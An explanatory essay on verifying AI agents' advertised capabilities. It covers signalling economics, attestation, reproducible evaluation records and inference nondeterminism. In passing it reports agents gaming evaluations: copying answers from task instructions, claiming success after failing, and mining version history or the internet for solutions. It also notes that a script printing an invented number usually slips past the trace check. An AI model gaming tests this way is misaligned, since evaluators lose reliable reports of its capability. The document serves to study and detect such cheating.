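# Verifying an AI agent's capabilities when its outputs vary and the test is hidden

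## Why screening and attestation depend on repeatable results

An AI agent is a language model together with the code, prompts and tools that let it complete a task. People and companies give work to agents, and agents give parts of it to one another. The provider offers an agent and makes claims about what it can do. The caller is the person or program that must decide whether to give the agent work. A caller can read the provider's claims and, later, the agent's answers, but cannot inspect the model, the prompts or the record of the agent's past mistakes.

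Mittal's *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of two agents that advertise the same skill: summarizing a contract's indemnification clauses, which settle which party covers the other's losses. One agent gets the summary right 92% of the time and the other 55%. Their listings read the same, both return fluent text within seconds, and a wrong summary arrives with no error message or delay. The two best-known protocols for calling agents and tools, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, have no field for how often a skill succeeds, so a provider can only list the skill or leave it out. The difference in reliability matters more when agents delegate in chains. If failures are independent, five of the weaker agents in a row produce a correct final result about 5% of the time, and five of the stronger ones about 66%.

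The caller can find out which agent is which through screening or attestation. In screening, the caller tests an agent before trusting it, for instance by having it summarize a contract for which the caller already has the correct summary. In attestation, a third party, the attester, tests the agent once and signs a statement of how it did, and many callers rely on that statement. Attestation is cheaper because good tests are expensive to write and run, but it requires the caller to believe the attester. The usual reassurance is that somebody else can repeat the test.

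### Hidden quality and its remedies

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses used cars to set out economists' standard account of markets in which the seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer does not. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price because buyers cannot tell them apart, and that price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and an owner sells only if the price is at least the car's quality. At a price p, the cars on offer therefore have an average quality of p/2. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so the average car on offer is worth three quarters of p to them, less than they would have to pay. The same holds at every price, so no cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. A provider who spends money on making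 an agent reliable is in the same position as the owner of a good car.

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) asked what the informed side can do about this, using job applicants as the example. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A quantity y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants gain from getting that much education, so the employer can infer productivity from the diploma. This works even if the education teaches nothing useful, but it would fail if education cost both groups the same, because everyone would then make the same choice. Spence called this difference in cost the critical assumption. Economists now call it the single-crossing condition, a name that the Royal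 Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) traces to James Mirrlees's work on taxation.

The uninformed side can also move first. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied insurers who cannot observe how accident-prone a customer is. An insurer can offer one contract with full cover at a high premium and another with partial cover at a low premium. Customers who often have accidents choose the first and those who rarely do choose the second, so their choices reveal their risk to the insurer. Economists call this screening, although the customers sort themselves and nobody examines them. Mittal uses the word more literally, for a caller who sets an agent a task and checks the answer, and it has that meaning from here on.

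Some evidence suggests that buyers of AI would use better information if they had it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people decisions to make, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and let them delegate each decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, some of them bad. Participants who saw nothing about quality delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing only each system's accuracy helped people avoid the bad ones. This benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when they dominated the pool. People remained cautious even with more information, and those who saw both of the experiment's quality scores delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. However, the experimenters supplied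 the scores, so the experiment did not test what happens when providers can inflate them, as they would want to in an open market.

### Mittal's two theorems

Mittal models that temptation directly. Providers come in two types. Type H has an agent with a high success rate and type L one with a low success rate, 0.92 and 0.55 in the running example. Each provider knows its own type and callers do not. Callers pay more, or send more work, to a provider they believe to be reliable. The model has three quantities:

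- g, the gain from overclaiming, is the difference between what a provider earns when callers take it for type H and what it earns when they take it for type L.
- c_H is what a credential, such as a passed test, costs a provider of type H.
- c is the extra cost to a provider of type L of getting the same credential, so that faking competence costs c_H + c in all.

If earnings simply equal the success rate that callers expect, g is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37.

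Theorem 1 covers a market in which claims are free and nobody checks them. No equilibrium in such a market separates the two types. An equilibrium is a state in which no provider gains by changing its behaviour and callers' beliefs fit what they observe. If one claim led callers to expect more than another, any provider making the weaker claim could switch to the stronger one at no cost and earn more. In equilibrium, callers therefore expect the same whatever the claim, and they treat every agent as average. With equal numbers of each type, the average reliability is 0.735. However, a provider who pays to improve an agent earns no more than one who does not, so Mittal derives as a corollary that no provider invests and reliability falls to the level of type L.

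Theorem 2 adds the credential. An equilibrium that separates the types exists if and only if

c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H.

The first condition makes the credential worthwhile for good providers (type H), who gain g by being recognised and will get the credential only if it costs them no more than that. The second condition deters weak providers (type L) from faking it. They would also gain g, so the total cost of faking, c_H + c, must be higher than g. If g is 0.37 and the credential costs a good provider 0.10, the extra cost of faking, c, must be more than 0.27. If the credential costs a good provider nothing, the second condition becomes c > g, the short form that Mittal uses in the body of the paper. The theorem shows only that separation is possible. Equilibria in which callers treat all providers alike also exist, and Mittal rules them out with a further standard assumption about how callers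 interpret an unexpected credential.

Theorem 2 takes c as given, but in a remark on the theorem Mittal names two sources for it. The first is the direct cost of passing the test, plus any penalty. The second is reputation. When providers and callers deal with each other repeatedly, a provider caught overclaiming loses future earnings, and this loss can raise c above g if providers care enough about the future and callers have a real chance of catching them. A calculation with the same success rates shows how a test alone can create the direct cost. Suppose the credential requires passing at least eight of ten fresh tasks, and providers can try as often as they like for a fixed fee per attempt. The 92% agent passes about 96% of the time and the 55% agent about 10% of the time, so the good provider pays for about one attempt on average and the weak provider for about ten. The nine extra fees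 are c. By Theorem 2, the test then separates the types whenever the fee is more than about a tenth of g and at most about 96% of it. Below that range, the weak provider gains by retrying until it passes, and above it the fee deters the good provider too.

Mittal acknowledges that the paper is conceptual and contains no measurements of a live system. It includes a simulation, averaged over 24 random starts, in which providers repeatedly choose whether to invest and what to claim. Without credentials, the market's reliability falls to 0.55 within a few rounds. With c set at 1.5 times g, it stays near 0.92, and as c rises past g, the share of providers that overclaim drops from a majority to almost none. The simulation did not involve a language model. Mittal stipulated the success rates and costs and assumed a perfect judge of right answers. The simulation therefore confirms the algebra but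 doesn't show how large c is for any real agent and test, and whether screening and attestation work in practice depends on that value.

### The attester as notary

The weakness of attestation is that a caller who does not trust the provider must now trust the attester, whom the provider may be paying. Mittal's main answer is to limit the attester to the role of a notary, who records how the agent performed without vouching that it is good. The attester picks a public test and fixes a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. It puts the agent through all the tasks once (one such pass is a run) and saves the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the agent did. Then it signs the result and publishes everything. The signature proves who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the run took place as described, or at all. To check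 that, a sceptical reader can run the agent again with the same test and seed, in full or on a few tasks picked at random.

Few callers would ever repeat the test, and few need to. An attester who signs 92% for an agent that scores 55% risks having even one reader repeat it. That risk is part of c, which is what the attester stands to lose by issuing a false credential.

This arrangement is modelled on a fix to web security. Browsers rely on certificate authorities, organisations that vouch that an encryption key belongs to a given website. In 2011 attackers compromised one of them, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates in its name. Engineers at Google responded with a scheme that Laurie, Langley and Kasper set out in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). The scheme keeps the authorities but puts the certificates they issue into public logs, which website owners can check for certificates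 they never requested. The logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance", as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling put it in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, but they let the people concerned detect it.

A log of this kind is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove old ones. The operator computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single hash represents the whole log. Any change to an old entry changes that final hash. About twenty hashes are enough to prove that a given certificate is among a million entries. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different readers, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party.

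Mittal proposes keeping attestations in the same kind of log as website certificates. This is a small technical step, since Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism could hold any kind of data. But a website's owner can recognise a false certificate at sight because they know which ones they requested. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about an agent's score, so a reader who finds "92%" in a log has nothing to compare it with until someone runs the test again. If the test can't be repeated, the log makes the score public but nobody can check it.

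Mittal concedes that two further gaps remain even when anyone can repeat the test. Repeating it costs money, and repetition exposes invented results but not a biased choice of test. An attester who tests an agent only on short contracts can publish a repeatable score that misleads anyone with long ones. Mittal therefore adds other safeguards, including bonds that dishonest attesters forfeit, multiple attesters, and callers' own experience of how an agent performs.

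### What fails when nobody can repeat the test

Of the five assumptions behind Mittal's results, the fourth, A4, is the one at risk. It adapts Spence's critical assumption by requiring that the credential cost a weak provider strictly more than a good one. Mittal notes that A4 presupposes tasks with checkable answers and fails for capabilities whose demonstration nobody can reproduce.

If readers can repeat the test, an attester who will sign a false score for money risks exposure with each false signature and will want payment for that risk. If readers cannot repeat it, a false score is no riskier to sign than a true one, and competition among such attesters can push its price down to that of an ordinary test. The extra cost c then falls to zero, apart from whatever reputation adds once callers have seen the agent's real work. With c at zero, Theorem 2 requires c_H to be at most g and also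 greater than g, which is impossible. Making the test more expensive does not help, because the good provider also pays the higher price.

Mittal concludes, in a list of limitations, that "screening and attestation lose force and the trust problem returns in full" when an agent's outputs vary at random or the test is private. Both conditions are common in practice. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and many of the better tests are secret.

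It is also stronger than the paper's argument. In the discussion of attesters, Mittal writes more cautiously that attestation without cheap repetition "reverts toward bare authority". Under Theorem 2, separation requires only that c exceed g − c_H, so faking need not be ruinous. An obstacle that lowers c does damage in proportion to the reduction, but the trust problem returns only when c drops below that threshold. In the ten-task test above, the agents succeed and fail at random and no two attempts look alike, yet the weak provider still pays ten times as much as the good one, provided that whoever runs the test is honest.

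Screening depends less on repeatable results than attestation does. A caller who tests an agent personally does not need anyone else to confirm the result. If the agent's outputs vary randomly, the caller has to set more tasks, which costs money, but the method still works. Keeping the test secret, if anything, helps, because a trial task with a known answer works best when the provider has never seen it. Varying outputs and hidden tests are mostly a problem for attestation, where one party has the evidence and another has to act on it.

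### Two kinds of repeat, two obstacles

How much randomness matters depends on what counts as repeating a test. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on how models behave when they run, argues that the word "reproducible" is incomplete without a stated level and an acceptance test for it. At the strictest level, a second run must produce identical tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At the loosest, overall scores must agree within an interval declared in advance. A level in between is for engineers who change the software or hardware that runs a model and need its score on a task to stay within a set tolerance.

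Two kinds of repeat matter for attestation, one at each end of that scale. An exact repeat is a second run that gives the same output token for token. A statistical repeat is a second set of runs whose scores agree with those of the first set within the expected random variation. If an agent has a 92% chance of passing each of 100 independent tasks, most of its runs will score between about 87 and 97. Scores of 90 and 94 therefore count as a statistical repeat, even if the two transcripts have no sentences in common.

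A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when its exact outputs do not repeat. Verma compared outputs from the same models with and without prefix caching, a common way to save computation by reusing work on text that several requests share. The text changed on 34 to 47% of prompts. On a set of school mathematics problems, between 1.1 and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, but about as many went from wrong to right, so the net change in accuracy was close to zero. A reader who required identical text would have rejected a sound result. These measurements cover particular models and one kind of task, and Verma warns against applying them to others without a fresh test.

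Researchers who use language models as instruments have come to a similar view. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) reports that the seed settings several companies offer make identical results more likely but do not guarantee them. It proposes a standard under which results must match within a stated tolerance rather than exactly. Part of its argument is that scholars long relied on research assistants to label documents by hand, and nobody considered it a flaw in the data that a second assistant would not have produced exactly the same labels.

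A statistical repeat is a weaker check than an exact one because random variation can hide small falsehoods. In an exact repeat, a single differing token is evidence that something differed between the two runs. On 100 tasks, one honest statistical repeat will expose an attester who reports 92% for an agent that really achieves 55%, but very probably not one who reports 94% for an agent that achieves 92%. A lie that small also brings little gain, which limits the harm, except in a market where a point or two decides which agent gets the work.

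The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, defines a measurement as reproducible if it can be obtained "with stated precision by a different team". *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) adopts this definition. The two obstacles in Mittal's sentence, randomness and secrecy, affect different parts of it. Randomness affects the precision and so limits what a repeat can show, though more runs or tighter control of the computer can recover some of that. Secrecy affects whether a different team can repeat the test. With a hidden test set, only the body that runs the test knows the tasks and answers. That body can repeat the test as often as it likes and learn a good deal from doing so, but everyone else must rely on what it reports.

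So solving one problem may not solve the other. Even if an agent gave identical output every time, an outsider could not check its score on a hidden test. Publishing the test would let the outsider try, but the agent's answers would still vary. The tasks could also end up in the training data of later models, whose scores on them would then be weak evidence of capability.

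## What a signed result must record, and what the record alone can show

An attester who acts as a notary signs a statement such as "this agent passed 92 of 100 tasks". To repeat the test, a second tester would also need to know which model the agent used, which company ran the model, how the scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around the model) worked, how long the agent had for each task and what counted as a pass. Any of these can change a score considerably. If the attester leaves them out, a second tester can get a different score even when the attester was honest, and a dishonest attester can blame any mismatch on a difference in setup.

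### The model and the route to it

Most agents send their requests to a hosted model, and several hosts may offer the same model. The serving route is the host and service that answers. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on 128 office tasks, such as joining spreadsheets and querying a database, through three different routes. It scored 26.12 out of 100 on the first, 62.25 on the second and 68.27 on the third. The first two hosts had limits that could not be identified from the model's name. The first rejected any request with more than four images, although the test's requests could contain thirteen. The second advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768.

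The team ran each route only once, so the six-point gap between the second and third may be chance. It also finished its checklist of host limits after the first two runs. It treats the three scores as a description, not a measurement of how much routes matter. Still, a 42-point gap between two copies of the same model is hard to attribute to chance.

Stenstrom and colleagues therefore score a whole system instead of a model name. They define the system by eight parts: the model version, the route, the numerical precision, the reasoning effort, the limits on requests and answers, the tools, the required output format and the testing software. If any part differs, they treat the result as belonging to a different system. Numerical precision is the number of bits the host uses for each of the model's internal numbers. Using fewer bits makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers.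 Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked at seven hosts and found only one, Together AI, that stated the precision of each model it served. They also note that Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not apply.

An attester often cannot find out all eight parts. The record should list any part it cannot find as "not disclosed", because a guess would mislead the next tester. Stenstrom and colleagues similarly write "default" in their table of settings when a host applied a value that it did not reveal.

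### The scaffold and its settings

An attester could truthfully sign very different scores for the same model, depending on the scaffold used. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar computer games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

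The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap, scoring 99.9% on the adapted setup and 62.7% on the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to memory. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

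In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already objected that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When its staff kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping messages, the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

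Both setups are valid. The standard one compares models under the same conditions, and a caller with a plain scaffold needs that score. The adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, so a caller who plans to use those features needs the adapted score. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

If a record omits a setting, a reader cannot simply correct for it, because that setting's effect can depend almost entirely on another setting. One example is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted scaffold, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level.

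The record also needs the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. The usual ones are temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, and top-p and top-k, which restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. These settings let a second tester draw from the same distribution of answers, but they do not guarantee the same answer, even at a temperature of zero. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, nine countries and the European Union advise outside testers to document and justify the settings. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents, but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

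A signed result must also record which tools the agent had, and above all whether it had internet access, since an agent may find the answers online. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, had been running a well-known programming test, SWE-bench Verified, with internet access while other testers ran it without. The test's documentation did not clearly specify either condition. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its staff noticed the difference only when they read transcripts that other testers had posted. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline.

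### The rules for counting

Two testers who agree on the setup can still get different scores from the same runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 87 professional tasks five times. It succeeded in 19.3% of attempts, passed 27.6% of the tasks at least once, and passed 13.8% all five times. A provider could advertise the highest figure without inventing anything, so the record must give the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

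A limit on tokens, time or tool calls determines when an unfinished task counts as a failure. Stenstrom and colleagues allowed twelve tool calls per task, and on eleven of the 128 tasks GPT-5.6 Luna used all twelve without giving a final answer. Counting those as failures put Luna fifth of eleven systems, with 78.65 points. If only valid responses had been scored, Luna would have come first with 90.10. A record therefore has to list exclusions and show how each affected the total.

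Retries can be hidden in the same way. For one system, the testing software resent two failed requests but did not record which tasks they belonged to. Stenstrom and colleagues calculated that these two requests could have moved the system's score by up to 2.86 points. Partly for that reason, they do not treat the system as clearly better or worse than those ranked next to it. They now want every result to include a count of requests, even when it is zero.

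The record should also include a version number for the grader, the program or person that marks the answers. In the same study, 24 answers from a system based on GLM-5.2 failed because they did not meet the required format. In 23 of them, the model had put a correctly formatted answer inside ordinary prose. A more lenient grader would have read most of these answers, though some might still have been wrong. If the grader is a model, the record should include its version, instructions and verdicts.

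The last item is the state of the environment, meaning the files, software and data that the agent finds when it starts. Some SWE-bench tasks, which ask an agent to repair real software, came with the project's version history, where agents could look for the repair. A second tester who removed that history would get a lower score from the same agent. Saving an image of the environment and its hash avoids this confusion.

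To keep all these entries from changing, Stenstrom and colleagues write them into a run plan and hash it. They add results to a run only if the new work has exactly the same hash, so nobody can change a setting halfway or replace a bad result on one task with a better attempt. An attester could also publish the hash before testing starts, so that readers could check that the attester did not adjust the plan after seeing the scores.

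### Model names that do not stay fixed

A complete record can still go out of date without anyone noticing. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change in a deployed system's behaviour that its operator does not disclose and tie to a named version and date. The change may be to the model itself or to the instructions, filters and routing around it. They examined the public documents and services of nine companies that develop models and offer them online, and counted how many gave outsiders the means to link a test result to the model in use:

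| What the company offers | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the fixed version it tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the model answering is the one in the evaluation | 0 |

Anthropic is the only company in the fourth row, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of its published figures are the highest from several internal versions. General model names are the worst choice for a record. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while DeepSeek's release notes listed ten changes to the model behind it. An attester should use a fixed version where one exists and always record the dates of the runs, since even a fixed version may sit behind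 a filter that changes. Proving that the host used that version requires other methods.

One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The study also measures what companies disclose rather than what they do, so a low count is not evidence that a company secretly changes its models.

Contracts can stop an outsider from repeating a test even when the record is good. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain uses that help competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that these clauses could extend to benchmarking. They note that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and that news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, and an attester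 who sells no models faces less risk. Stenstrom and colleagues read the terms for every access route they used and found that only one explicitly banned benchmarking.

That one ban applied to the third host in their comparison, the one with the score of 68.27, so they withheld the host's name. By their own definition, the result lacks part of its identity, and they concede that no reader can repeat it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

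Eventually the model becomes unavailable, though not everywhere at once. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed an end date of 10 September. For one of Cohere's models, the gap between the two dates was eleven months. During the gap, a reader can still test the model through the other host, but a result that disagrees with the record would prove little because the serving route is different. The hosting company Replicate has a better arrangement, which identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An attester who tests a model with public weights can also store a copy.

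Once every host has dropped a closed model, nobody can repeat a signed result for it, and readers can examine only what the attester saved. The loss to a caller is limited, because an agent that relied on the model must by then be using another one, which the old score does not cover. It therefore makes sense for an attestation to expire when its model version is withdrawn.

### Checking a result without running the agent again

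Saved files still allow a surprising amount of checking. Sediqin and colleagues designed four checks for a result that someone has already recorded:

- They run the grader again on the agent's saved output and compare the verdict with the recorded score.
- They trace each correct value in the answer through the transcript. It should come from code that the agent ran or from a source that the task allowed it to use. If the agent typed in a correct value that it never computed or read, or copied one that it was supposed to compute, the pass does not count as earned.
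- They compare the agent's final message with the result of the new grading, to catch an agent that reports success after failing.
- They look at five runs of the same task and ask whether all of them fall in the same band: pass, partial credit or fail.

The first three checks need only saved files. The fourth needs repeated runs, but it can use saved runs too. Every verdict follows fixed rules, although in the second and third checks GPT-5.5, a language model, labels unclear evidence by a majority of three votes.

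The team applied the checks to five agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments. It then did the same with five agents on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. On the first test, only 50 of the 108 tasks had five runs from every agent, so the combined results cover those 50.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
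|---|---|---|
| Passes on record | 84 | 180 |
| Passes whose repeated runs changed band | 20 (23.8%) | 68 (37.8%) |
| Passes that clear regrading and repetition | 34 (40.5%) | 90 (50.0%) |
| Passes that clear all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks for annotating genetic variants, and the grader confirmed the score. But the agent had copied the correct value from the task's instructions instead of computing it as required. Its five repeated runs scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The Sonnet agent also earned full marks on a task on pricing stock options. The researchers could trace all 60 of its values to computations or permitted sources, and it earned full marks again in all five repeats.

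The 22.6% figure is the share of passes that met the combined test, not the share that were genuine, because a pass also fails that test when nobody can check it. Ten of the 84 passes came from tasks whose grader would not run outside the original system, and excluding them raises the share to 25.7%. Others failed because the agent had left no values to trace. Repeating a run can only count against a pass, because a pass is already the top result. Some recorded failures became passes when repeated, and across all tasks the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A statistical repeat could therefore confirm a signed average for a whole test even though many of the individual passes behind it would not recur.

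On Agents' Last Exam, between two and nine of each agent's recorded passes became failures when the researchers ran the grader again. Chance in the grader is unlikely to be the cause, since it always returned the same verdict when they ran it five times on the same output. Something else probably differed between the two gradings, such as the saved files, the software or the pass mark. A record that specified all three would help a reader find out which.

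The repetition check is unreliable with so few runs. In one set of tests, 22 of 87 tasks (25.3%) changed band for the Sonnet agent. In another set, which used 50 of the same tasks and the same settings, 23 (46.0%) did. At the first set's rate, a random selection of 50 would have contained about 13. The researchers conclude that each verdict of "stable" or "unstable" is only a sample, though the published settings cannot rule out an unannounced change at the host. The check also tests only whether the repeats agree with each other, so one of the 19 passes that cleared everything counted as stable even though it had full marks on record and scored zero in all five repeats.

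Two of the checks use a model, so their accuracy has to be assessed separately. The researchers examined by hand all 63 cases in which the second check had failed the Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and agreed with every one. They also planted correct answers in runs that had passed the check. It caught 36 of 38 when the answer had no source, but only 2 of 45 when a piece of code had written it, so an agent that has a script print an invented number will usually go undetected. The rules-only row of the table shows that rules still reject half or more of the passes without a model's judgement. The study comes from the research group of a vendor, Centific, and each agent had only 13 to 20 passes on Agents' Last Exam. That is too few to rank the agents, but most of each agent's passes failed at least one check.

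For Terminal-Bench, the researchers took all five runs of each task from the test's public leaderboard. They carried out every check, including the one on repetition, with files that other people had posted, without running any agents themselves. An attester who publishes five runs instead of one lets readers do the same.

None of this proves that the files are authentic. An attester willing to invent a score could run a strong agent, save its transcripts and sign them under a weak agent's name, and the transcripts would pass all four checks. The record is still more expensive to fake than a bare number. It raises c, the extra cost of faking competence in Mittal's Theorem 2, but by little more than the cost of running a good agent through the test.

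### Sharing transcripts

Transcripts let people other than the attester recheck results when someone later finds a flaw in the test. After testers discovered that agents could exploit the version history in SWE-bench, they checked the logs on its public leaderboard to see which results this had affected. With only the scores, they would have had to rerun every agent, which would have been impossible for any that no longer existed.

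CAISI recommends sharing as much as the circumstances allow. An attester with a public test can release all the transcripts. If the tasks must stay secret, releasing transcripts for a representative subset has similar benefits and keeps the rest of the test hidden. If the attester can't release even those, for example because of commercial secrets, it can still describe the configuration and how it reviewed the transcripts for cheating.

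A subset of the transcripts is good for detecting a wrong setting that affects every task, such as internet access, but much worse for detecting rare cheating. If an agent cheated on five tasks out of 100, a random sample of ten transcripts would miss all five about 58% of the time. The attester also should not be free to choose the sample, because they could leave out embarrassing cases. Publishing a transcript usually reveals the secret task.

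Most testers don't have time to read every transcript, so CAISI uses several language models to flag suspicious passages for people to review. It found the models more reliable when they were given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. The record should include both the review and its method, because a finding of "no cheating" means little if readers don't know how the attester looked for it.

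### A specimen record

The record below is for an invented agent that summarises indemnification clauses, tested on an invented public set of 100 contracts. The hashes are shortened.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and provider | ClauseReader 2.3, from Example Legal Tools |
| Attester and payment | Example Testing Office; the provider paid a fixed fee, due whatever the score |
| Dates of runs | 2 to 4 November 2026 |
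| Model version | example-large-2026-09-15, a fixed version |
| Serving route | The developer's own service, with no switching to other hosts; content filter on by default |
| Numerical precision | Not disclosed |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; top-p 0.95; top-k default, value not disclosed; no seed available |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Scaffold | Provider's code, hash 7c1e…; keeps reasoning between steps; summarises conversations above 150,000 tokens |
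| Tools | Document reader and text search; no internet access |
| Limits per task | 40,000 output tokens, 20 tool calls, 10 minutes; reaching a limit counts as a failure |
| Test | Indemnity-100, version 1.2, hash e90b…; public since March 2026, so the model may have seen it in training |
| Environment | Saved image, hash 52da…; reset before every task; contains no answers or version history |
| Grader | Version 1.4, hash b3f8…; a pass requires all four key terms of the clause to match the reference; no model judge |
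| Attempts | Five runs of 100 tasks, with one attempt per task in each run |
| Scores by run | 91, 94, 92, 90 and 93 |
| Overall result | 460 of 500 attempts passed (92.0%); 84 tasks passed every time, 13 sometimes and 3 never |
| Exclusions and retries | The host failed to respond to two attempts; the attester repeated both and they passed; as failures they would make the result 91.6% |
| Transcripts | All 500 published with the agent's outputs, plus the two failed requests; hash of the full set 0d46… |
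| Review for cheating | Two language models flagged 11 transcripts; a person read those and 25 others chosen at random, and found no cheating |
| Taken on trust | The host's statement of which model version answered |
| Expiry | When the developer withdraws or changes the model version, or the provider changes the scaffold |
| Signature | Example Testing Office, 6 November 2026, covering every entry above |

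## Making a model give the same output twice

A second tester who follows every line of this record will almost certainly get different transcripts. Mittal's notary fixes a seed so that others can repeat the test, but a seed controls only the random choices built into the software. The model's arithmetic also varies slightly between runs, and the agent's environment changes as web pages, clocks and tool speeds change. An exact repeat requires controlling all of these.

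### Randomness by design

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software called the sampler converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. At a temperature of zero, the sampler skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit.

A model can repeat its output exactly even at higher temperatures, because a computer's random numbers follow from the seed by a fixed rule. But a server works on many requests at once, and each request has to get the same random numbers whatever else the server is doing. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains how SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, solves this. SGLang computes random noise from the seed, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest total, so the same logits and seed always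 give the same token.

That helps only if the logits are the same each time, and usually they are not, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer came up 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

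### How other people's requests change an answer

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, and Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a format that keeps three. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 is rounded from 1253.4 to 1250. With a third number, the order of addition can change the total. Adding another 23.4 to 1250 gives 1273.4, which rounds to 1270. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and 1230 + 46.8 is 1276.8, which rounds to 1280. When the lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals, although the exact sum was zero.

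A model adds up many numbers, and the order in which it adds them depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch because this makes better use of the chip. A chip has many cores that share the additions, and the software divides the work according to how much there is. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores and a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If that row is the only work, one core computes a + b while the other computes c + d, and the chip then adds the two results. If there are four such rows, there are enough for each core to work on whole rows, so it adds a, b, c and d from left to right. The rounding can differ between the two cases even though the numbers in the row are the same.

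The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no caller can see or control. The content of their requests does not seem to affect the output. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, varied the other texts in a batch and never found that they affected the request under study; only the shape of the batch did.

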